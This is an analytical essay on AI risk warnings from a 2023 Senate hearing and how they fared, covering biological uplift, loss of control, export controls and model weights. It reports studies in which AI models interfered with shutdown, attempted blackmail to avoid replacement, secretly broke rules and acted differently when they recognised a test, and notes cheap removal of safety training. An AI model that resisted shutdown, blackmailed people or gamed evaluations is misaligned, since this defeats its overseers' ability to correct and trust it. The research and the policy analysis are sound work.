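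A weaker form of Amodei's argument still holds despite this objection. He had called scarce expertise one barrier among several, and removing it would still leave fewer. That matters less for a complete novice, who lacks almost everything, than for someone with a biology degree and access to a laboratory, who may lack only a few pieces of knowledge and can recognise more of the model's mistakes. The trials with novices could miss most of the danger from such people.

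### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before the results of the laboratory trial came out. Their safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold of dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, although it had not confirmed this.

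OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) treated the system as "High" in biological capability, although it acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions were precautionary, so they are evidence that the companies had become unsure about the risk, but they do not show that novices could now build weapons.

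Anthropic's judgement in 2026 was firmer. In June, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This was a claim about what the model could do, not merely a precaution, but it concerned groups with money and skills, whereas the 2025 decisions concerned people with basic training. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a higher threshold, called CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The company both wrote that threshold and decided whether its own model had crossed it, so outsiders still relied heavily on its word, as the senators had in 2023.

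Stronger safeguards can hinder legitimate researchers, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one organisation that uses Claude to speed up the analysis of biological data and automate the design of experiments. A classifier that blocks an attacker's question may also block a legitimate researcher's. This gives a company a commercial reason against declaring too readily that a model has crossed a threshold, which makes the precautionary decisions somewhat more credible as signs of real concern.

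### How the forecast turned out

Amodei was right that models would become much better at the relevant science. His claim that they might supply all the missing pieces within two to three years was less accurate. Hong and colleagues ran their trial almost exactly two years after the hearing, with the classifiers switched off, so it comes close to the case without guardrails that he had described. The models still gave novices wrong details on an essential task, so the early end of his forecast was too early for novices.

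The later end is harder to judge because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the considerably more capable models of 2026. The best evidence in Amodei's favour is Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, which fell within his three years but comes from his own company. It suggests that he may have been about right for well-resourced groups, though those groups had fewer pieces missing to begin with.

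Nobody has publicly reported a large biological attack carried out with the help of AI, but this doesn't refute Amodei's warning. He described a substantial risk that people would gain the ability to carry out such an attack, not a certainty that someone would use it. He also made the risk conditional on a lack of safeguards, which the leading companies then strengthened. These qualifications made the forecast very hard to disprove publicly. He never said how many more people would be able to carry out an attack, or how much training they would already have, so even a perfect trial with the models of 2026 would leave room for argument about whether he was right.

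## The warning that people could lose control of AI systems

The other great danger that Bengio and Russell described to the Senate was that an AI system could cause harm while pursuing some ordinary goal, and people would be unable to stop it. Unlike a biological attack, this could happen without anyone intending harm. The two professors reached this warning through different reasoning, which affects how one should read the experiments that came later.

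### Bengio's argument from goals

Bengio began by separating an AI system's goal from its competence, meaning how well it can achieve that goal. Developers can improve a system's competence without changing its goal, so making a system more competent doesn't correct a badly chosen goal. Anyone who can instruct a capable system can also replace a useful goal, such as summarising a report, with a harmful one, such as producing disinformation.

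Bengio then applied his comparison between goals and contracts to shutting down an AI system. Economists have long studied contracts that leave something out, and he reminded the senators that this problem was the subject of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Economics. A developer setting a goal might similarly fail to specify that people must remain able to switch the system off. A system that can plan may work out that it will fail at its task if someone turns it off, so staying on becomes one of its goals. If someone then tries to turn it off, Bengio wrote, "a conflict may ensue". This could happen even if nobody programmed the system to preserve itself, although he thought a creator might do that on purpose.

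Bengio admitted that this might sound like science fiction, and he brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but he called it "sound and real computer science". Omohundro had already made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), reasoning that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

The reasoning holds for a system that plans far ahead, can represent the fact that people may switch it off, and has a goal that doesn't allow for this. The systems of 2023 hardly fit that description. The reasoning also establishes only a tendency, since a system could have a reason to stay on but no means of doing so, or a weak reason that the rest of its training outweighs.

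Bengio expected that developers of very capable systems would fail if they tried to repair a goal each time it went wrong, because people tend to fix a loophole only after something has exploited it, and some of the harm done by then could be irreparable.

He compared loss of control with two scenarios in which AI is merely a tool. Either a person deliberately uses the tool to do harm, or the tool fails, as when a lending algorithm trained on biased data turns down people of colour. His gravest example of failure was a subtly misaligned military system, which could be disastrous during a nuclear alert because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation. The AI doesn't resist correction in either scenario, so a bank that discovers bias in its lending algorithm can replace it. Loss of control begins when the system's own plans include preventing people from correcting or replacing it.

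Sceptics often asked how code running on a computer could hurt anybody. Bengio answered by imagining a system with superhuman skill at programming and hacking, an internet connection and a bank account. He thought it would be hard to guarantee that such a system wouldn't copy itself to other machines, earn money by fraud, or pay people to do things for it. He was right, but his argument depends mostly on the assumption that the system is superhuman, and it leaves open whether anybody will build such a system and what it would try to do.

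### Four conditions for serious harm

Bengio identified four conditions behind any major harm from AI, all of which governments could influence: access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions. His imaginary system with the bank account shows how they could combine if a firm told it to make as much money as possible.

Access concerns who may run the system and what duties they have. Bengio compared this to flying passenger jets, which very few people may do, and only after checks on their skill and character. A licensed firm would have to test and monitor the system, while a firm that had downloaded the weights might do neither. Misalignment is the gap between the goal "make money" and what the firm actually wants, which presumably includes obeying the law and stopping on request. Raw intellectual power determines whether the system can devise a fraud that its owners would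 miss. Bengio suggested monitoring the algorithms, compute and data that this power depends on. Scope of actions is what the system can reach. Even a brilliant and badly misaligned system could do little damage at first if it had a spending limit of $100 and no way to open new accounts.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Bengio told Blumenthal that good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI, meaning one acting harmfully outside human control, by "maybe a factor of 100". He mentioned calculations but didn't present them. If the four conditions were independent, reductions in them would multiply, so cutting each to a little under a third would cut the overall risk a hundredfold. Bengio also never gave a starting probability, and the figure means little without one. A hundredfold cut would matter far more if the risk started at one in ten than if it started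 at one in a million.

The conditions also affect one another. A capable enough system might widen its own scope by persuading people to help it. A single leak of the weights would permanently end control over access.

The industry later went against two of Bengio's more specific suggestions. He wanted strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) until there was clear evidence that they were safe, because they may develop goals that nobody intended. He also wanted to limit how highly capable systems could act on the internet. By 2026, companies were training their leading models partly by reinforcement learning and selling them as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

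### Russell's problem of control

Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, asked how people can keep power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Alan Turing had gloomily answered in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival. He was not worried about machines becoming conscious, since a stronger chess program beats a human player whether or not it feels anything.

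He traced the problem to how his field defines intelligence. Early AI researchers settled on the view that a machine is more intelligent the more likely it is to achieve its objective, which people supply. The King Midas problem is that if the objective is slightly wrong, a better machine achieves the wrong thing more thoroughly.

Russell's main real-world example was social media, where companies trained recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks. In his opening statement, he told the senators without qualification that the algorithms had learned to do this by manipulating users and polarising societies. He was more careful in his written statement, where he based the claim on theoretical analysis, simulations and common sense, and complained that the platforms' secrecy prevented large-scale experiments. The claim was therefore plausible but still a hypothesis.

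Russell thought more intelligent systems could prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve the objective they had been given. His argument was close to Bengio's, but he blamed the fixed objective itself. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017), he had helped develop an alternative in which the machine doesn't know exactly what its user wants.

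Suppose such a machine is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the user knows whether the action is good, the machine can instead propose it and leave its off switch working. The user will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so this option is worth 6 on average. The machine's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to let the user correct it.

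The machine no longer has that reason to leave its off switch alone if it is certain the action is good. If the user makes mistakes, for example by wrongly switching the machine off 5 percent of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.5 and disabling it is worth 10. A machine with a fixed objective is always in this position. Russell conceded that the technology based on this idea was far from ready to be a legal requirement.

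Russell saw a different problem with language models, which may pick up goals from the text they imitate. He thought a model would learn these goals as separate "modes", much as it learns separate languages, and that the conversation would activate one or another. The goals could conflict, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots daily, even an unplanned push in one direction could matter. Russell imagined chatbots gradually making people more hostile to China, and so making nuclear war more likely for no good reason.

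A more carefully written goal would help against the danger Bengio described, but much less against the one Russell described, because developers don't know which goals the model has absorbed. Bengio's argument about shutdown also applies only to a system that plans, while one that imitates might resist shutdown because the conversation resembles the many stories in which machines resist it. Resistance should depend mainly on whether a shutdown would interrupt the task if Bengio's mechanism is at work, and more on the wording if the system is imitating.

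### The objections of 2023

Yann LeCun had long rejected the idea that intelligent machines would want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that evolution gave humans that drive, and that a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. Russell usually replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

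Russell's reply shows that AI could be dangerous without a drive to dominate, but engineers might still notice a robot guarding its off switch and correct the fault in the next version. The main disagreement is about whether early failures will be small enough to learn from. Most technologies became safe that way. Bengio's warning about irreparable loopholes implied that very capable AI would be an exception, a claim for which he gave reasons but, understandably, no examples.

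Other critics found the subject too speculative. In 2023 the case for the warning rested on arguments, analogies and a few odd conversations with chatbots. In *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, a summary published on the day of the hearing, Bengio wrote that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. But a lack of proof that something is safe is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Some of Russell's own evidence suggested that AI was less capable than it looked. His research group had shown that an average player could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by adopting an unusual style of play.

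Bengio accepted that the most extreme risks were very uncertain but said he leaned towards prudence because so much was at stake. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that a plane would not be allowed to take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land safely. The comparison is less persuasive than it sounds, because cancelling one flight does little harm and aviation experts can draw on a long record of crashes. Serious disagreement among leading researchers is a much better reason to fund research into who is right than to stop AI development, and Bengio asked for a great deal of such research.

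The complaint about distraction was more political. In a March 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, argued that the harms of AI were already here and came from companies' choices. A *Nature* editorial that June urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. At the hearing, Hawley said his own "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

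The witnesses could answer that their proposals also covered present harms. Bengio included biased algorithms among his scenarios and wrote that people play a critical role in every kind of harm from AI. But the objection is reasonable where the remedies conflict. Licences that keep powerful models away from reckless users also concentrate them in a few companies, as Hawley feared. Bengio recognised this problem and proposed requiring a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or public-interest objectives.

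### Experiments on shutdown

By 2025, researchers could test parts of the argument on real models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the non-profit Palisade Research, reports the best-known test. A model worked through simple problems on a computer and learned along the way that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Across more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. The models differed widely, with interference in as many as 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction to leave the shutdown mechanism alone.

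Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, had already looked for the cause in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using an earlier version of the same test. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers added a clear instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, both in Gemini and in two OpenAI models. The resistance therefore looks far more like a result of unclear instructions than of a drive to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because Bengio's point was that nobody can think of every necessary instruction in advance.

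Some of Palisade's results fit Russell's account better. Models resisted more often when told they would never run again, although this didn't affect whether they could finish the problems. Perhaps the phrase recalls stories in which a machine fights for its existence. The experiment can't settle this, since no one can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 percent. These figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real office, because Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off less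 harmful options. They also knew of no comparable case in real use. But the result does show that ordinary safety training had not made such behaviour impossible.

### Self-replication and awareness of tests

A system that resists shutdown poses little danger if people can unplug the computer, but it becomes much harder to stop if it can copy itself elsewhere. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the skills needed to do this in *RepliBench*. They divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights, setting up the copy on new computers and keeping it running, and wrote 20 groups of tasks to cover these.

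Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of 20. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably. Counting one success in ten attempts also overstates a model's ability to escape, because nine failed attempts would probably attract attention. But the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

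All such tests become harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

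Other studies found signs that models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence of cause and effect. The researchers' training reduced how often OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and when the researchers altered that awareness, the behaviour changed too. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

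A model that recognises it is being tested might behave well for that reason, or it might play the villain because the scene is obviously staged, so the results could be distorted in either direction. The 2025 experiments also used weaker models than those of late 2026. A laboratory setting no longer guaranteed that a test had no real effects, since AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during security evaluations in 2026.

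### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio led the largest attempt to weigh this evidence, the second *International AI Safety Report*, published on 3 February 2026. It had more than 100 expert authors and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* noted that the report summarised the science and made no specific policy recommendations.

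The International AI Safety Report 2026 was more restrained about loss of control than one might expect from its chair. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems lacked the capabilities to pose the full risk but were improving in relevant areas. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* also mentioned progress in autonomous operation. A more troubling finding, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was that some models could distinguish evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release.

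*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Russell and Hinton among its contributors, so some of the people who had issued the warning were also assessing it. But it also lists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI is a "normal technology" and that fears of superintelligence are a poor guide to policy. A group this mixed would have struggled to agree on anything alarming without good evidence. Its judgement that systems were not yet capable enough for people to lose control of them is the best available answer for early 2026, though more capable models appeared within months.

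The report also defined loss of control narrowly. Its definition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". None of the experiments came close to meeting this definition. They showed some of its elements separately, in models that people could still switch off.

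### Amodei's indirect approach

Amodei took a position between the professors and their critics. He considered the long-term risks serious enough for Anthropic to design tests for their early signs, but too abstract for direct legislation, and he wanted lawmakers to practise on nearer dangers. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) had described his short-, medium- and long-term categories of risk two weeks before the hearing.

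Russell agreed that this was difficult, writing that nobody knew how to define a safety criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that pose an existential risk, or even how to identify their precursors. But he concluded that legislators should immediately prohibit particular dangerous behaviours, including self-replication.

Amodei's strategy was partly sensible. In his closing recommendations to Hawley, he called testing a scaffolding that legislators could build on, meaning that a government that began with one danger could later add others, including autonomous replication. Trained staff, access to models before release and the legal power to block a release would be useful against almost any risk. Tests of ability also transfer fairly well from one danger to another, because *RepliBench* measures what a model can do, much as a biological test does.

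Years of testing AI models for biological risks would give a regulator little experience in testing what a model is inclined to do. A biosecurity expert asks what a model could do for a person who wants to cause harm. Someone testing for loss of control has to find out what the model will do when nobody has asked for harm, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

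The strategy of using the biological danger as practice for handling loss of control also relied on the biological danger arriving first, with enough time in between. Amodei himself had warned that truly autonomous models might follow soon after it. In 2025, the same year Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards, researchers reported models interfering with shutdown, so early signs of loss of control overlapped with the biological risk.

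California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must deal with, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. Amodei was too pessimistic about whether legislators could name the danger, but he had a point about how hard it would be to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature on AI and other safety-critical industries and found no adequate basis for a common, workable definition.

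Which events count as loss of control depends on the definition. The European code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that sometimes blocks its own shutdown, as in Palisade's experiment, arguably fits that description, even if someone can cut its power a minute later. The same event wouldn't count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority, so companies had a legal duty to assess a risk that scientists were still learning how to measure.

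## The proposal to guard chips and trained models

Amodei's first recommendation to the senators was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, by which he meant the machines that make chips, the chips that train AI models, and the trained models themselves. Doing so would not require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is. Amodei wrote that it would preserve the American lead and keep the technology away from bad actors.

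He thought a bad actor could get a powerful model even if Anthropic and other responsible companies were careful. They could build one from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt one that its developer had published. Export controls on chips and equipment make building a model harder, computer security makes stealing one harder, and limits on publication leave fewer models to adapt.

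### Why chips are easier to control than software

Amodei told Hawley that he had chosen these parts of the supply chain because they contain bottlenecks, meaning steps that few suppliers can perform. The clearest example is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the leading AI chips. Russell said the most advanced chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars. A government that wants to restrict these goods has to deal with only a few companies, which sell expensive products to customers they know.

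Software is much harder to contain. A better training algorithm is an idea, so it spreads through papers and engineers who change jobs. A finished model is a file that can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes each, the 175 billion numbers that Russell attributed to ChatGPT take up 350 gigabytes.

Amodei's formula for AI progress shows how much chips could matter. If a country could copy every new algorithm but couldn't get more or faster chips, its rivals' computing power would grow between 2.8-fold and 10-fold a year at Amodei's rates while its own stood still. If they started level, the rivals would have 23 to 1,000 times as much after three years. This is the most that export controls could achieve at those rates, because no real country is that isolated. Companies can stockpile chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad and eventually make their own.

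Amodei wanted a lead over China partly because it would make regulation easier. He admitted that strict safety tests might slow American companies substantially. If they were one month ahead, a three-month delay for testing would put them behind, but with a year's lead they would still be ahead. He said supply chain policy would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

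American developers probably already had room for some delay. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell had visited China the month before and thought people slightly overstated the threat it posed. He said Chinese developers had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as the American originals. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, which is enough to allow a three-month delay.

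But a lead gives a government time to regulate without giving it a reason to, and politicians who fear losing the lead may oppose any delay, however far ahead the country is. Congress had still not made safety tests compulsory by autumn 2026.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States had begun to restrict this trade before Amodei testified. In October 2022, the Commerce Department limited sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions for Chinese customers that fell just within the limits. The department tightened the rules a year later to cover those too. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on equipment in 2023. The Dutch government had already refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

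The controls on equipment have probably held up best. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of ASML's most advanced kind of machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

Policy on chips changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it reversed that decision in July.

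A larger reversal followed in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and carried a 25 percent tariff. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers. That limit is generous if the aim is to preserve a lead, although American companies could also buy newer chips. By the autumn, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's latest, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

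China received far fewer chips than Washington approved. In November 2026, a House committee released licensing records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had applied to sell 3.44 million chips to China, and the department had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter (Head Topics, *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, 2026). The records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li had described deliveries as negligible in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

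The Chinese government was itself holding up imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue, for the H200 and other licensed chips of its generation. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

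Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. According to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If both reports are right, the department screened buyers less strictly than the written conditions suggest.

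A company can also train a model on chips it doesn't own. On 16 November 2026, the government issued rules against foreign data centres using advanced American chips to serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Head Topics described the rules as a licence requirement for renting out large amounts of computing capacity. China promised countermeasures.

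Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until that month, had long argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The restrictions may well have strengthened China's wish for its own chips. But China blocked most of the H200s after Washington approved them, so allowing sales again did not remove that wish. American policy can probably delay a Chinese chip industry, but it seems unlikely to prevent one.

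### Hawley's questions about Taiwan

Amodei was worried about American technology reaching the wrong people. Hawley was more worried about America's dependence on foreign suppliers and asked whether Congress should limit or ban components manufactured in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that issue and suggested thinking "a little bit in the other direction", about where the products of the American supply chain end up.

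A ban on Chinese components would have done little about the dependence that Hawley went on to describe, since the leading AI chips come from Taiwan. But the question was reasonable, because the United States and its allies don't control every bottleneck in the supply chain. Earlier that month, China had announced that exporters would need licences to sell gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

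Hawley then asked what would happen to AI production if China successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei replied that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Russell said that if the invasion happened tomorrow, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". He understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories in that event, so China would not simply take over their capacity. Hawley answered that sabotage would be the best case and called for "strategic decoupling" from China wherever possible in the supply chain.

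An invasion would mainly stop American companies from adding computing power, which the growth Amodei had described to the senators depended on. The companies would keep their existing computing power for some years, because the chips already in American data centres would be unaffected.

Amodei thought chip production was moving out of Taiwan too slowly. He expected some very dangerous applications of AI within two to three years, but thought moving production to the United States would take more like five or seven, and companies had started on only a small part of it. By these estimates, the United States would depend on Taiwan throughout the period that worried him most, up to mid-2026, and then until sometime between 2028 and 2030.

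Part of the production has since moved to Arizona. TSMC announced its first factory there in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading generation of chips. But the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which combines processor and memory in a finished unit. Intel cancelled the German factory that Russell had mentioned to Hawley as an alternative. TSMC took more than four years to get one factory running, so five to seven years to move the industry looks realistic or even optimistic.

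### The theft of model weights

Amodei wrote that trained models were vulnerable to "export" through theft or uncontrolled release. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of the whole training run and can remove the safeguards. Amodei wanted the law to hold developers of frontier models to stringent cybersecurity standards. On the day of the hearing, Anthropic published recommendations that included requiring a colleague's approval before any employee could reach the most sensitive systems.

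The size of the file offers some protection. At a gigabit per second, a thief could copy 350 gigabytes in about 47 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than three days, which gives its security staff far more time to notice. Anthropic introduced controls on outgoing traffic in May 2025, along with its stronger biological safeguards. But it did not design these protections to stop the most capable state attackers, and Amodei had told Hawley that the thieves he worried about included a "state actor."

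RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. These levels give companies and governments a common scale but are not legally binding.

The American government's licensing system of January 2025 covered exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government withdrew the whole system that May. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum level of security. This is considerably weaker than what Amodei asked for.

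Good security also doesn't stop a competitor from copying much of what a model can do. In distillation, developers train a new model on an existing model's answers, which they can collect by posing as ordinary customers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this to Claude on a large scale. Amodei did not include distillation in his 2023 list.

### Russell's proposal to run only safe programs

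Russell thought it was "essentially impossible" to police the spread of software, so he proposed controlling what computers will run. Ordinary computers run almost any program unless their security software recognises it as malicious, whereas Russell wanted computers to run only programs they had confirmed were safe. Someone who had stolen or downloaded a dangerous AI system would then be unable to run it.

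The simplest check is a cryptographic signature. An authorised producer signs each program, and the hardware rejects any program without a valid signature. Russell noted that many web browsers already make a similar check. But whoever decides which producers to authorise gains great power over everyone else's software.

Russell therefore preferred that each program come with a mathematical proof that it is safe. This idea, known as proof-carrying code, comes from a 1997 paper by the computer scientist George Necula. It works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The producer finds the proof once and the user's machine quickly checks it, so the user doesn't have to trust the producer.

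Like export controls, the proposal depends on there being few advanced chip factories. Russell told Blumenthal that bad actors would need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to develop their own hardware and avoid the check. He conceded that the change would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". Chipmakers would have to build in the check, and software companies would have to supply signatures or proofs for everything they sell. He suggested that software companies could speed up the change by releasing new versions of their products that run only on the new machines. Meanwhile, existing computers, including those in data centres that are powerful enough to run a stolen model, would still run any software.

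Deciding what the proof should establish is even harder. Proof-carrying code can establish narrow properties, such as that a program never reads memory it isn't permitted to read. A program that runs a language model could pass that test while the model explains how to make a poison, because the danger is in the weights, which the program treats as data. The hardware would need a proof about how the weights behave, and Russell had conceded that nobody could yet define the safety criterion it would have to prove. Signatures are feasible much sooner, but they require the kind of licensing authority that Russell hoped to avoid.

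His proposal also fits badly with export controls. It needs every maker of advanced chips to cooperate, while export controls encourage China to develop chipmakers that Western governments can't influence. In the long run, the proposal would probably require China's agreement.

### The deliberate release of weights

If a company publishes its model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Amodei told the senators that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, change it after someone abuses it and cut off that user. Nobody can recall copies of published weights, and Amodei said that once the weights are public, "It's entirely out of your hands".

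When Blumenthal asked for remedies, Bengio said one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could achieve this because very few companies could train such models. He believed only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous, but he quoted Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if the bombs were software.

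Bengio had also warned that people could cheaply retune a published model. Soon afterward, *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reported that retuning one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 had removed its safety training without damaging its general abilities.

Bengio wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous and to keep revising the definition, so that developers would evaluate such systems carefully before releasing them. He also proposed that universities set up ethics boards for AI research, like those in medicine, because a rich bad actor could take published code and train a much larger system with it.

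Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, but his position was narrower. He thought the benefits of releasing small and medium-sized models might outweigh the risks. He called the risks of even the largest open models released so far "relatively limited" and wasn't sure he had an objection to them. He worried about what would happen if companies kept publishing larger models for another two or three years. He also considered "open source" a misnomer, because the term normally suggests small developers improving shared code, whereas large companies were spending tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on these models. He wanted the Senate to challenge advocates of open release to make safeguards that users can't easily remove.

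Model size is a convenient basis for a threshold, but the right threshold changes as algorithms improve. At Amodei's rate of algorithmic progress, developers could reach the same ability after three years with an eighth of the compute. A fixed compute limit that excluded a dangerous model in 2023 might therefore allow an equally capable one in 2026. Bengio's changing definition avoids this problem but requires a regulator that can keep up with the technology.

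Russell discussed releasing models in terms of liability. He asked the senators to imagine a corporation that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets, and a customer who buys several pounds and makes a bomb. Nobody would think a printed warning not to use more than three ounces in one place absolved the company. Russell said the open-source community had to consider whether it should be liable for publishing things that are "ripe for misuse". He also wanted a way to trace harmful output back to a model and its origin, so that victims would know whom to sue.

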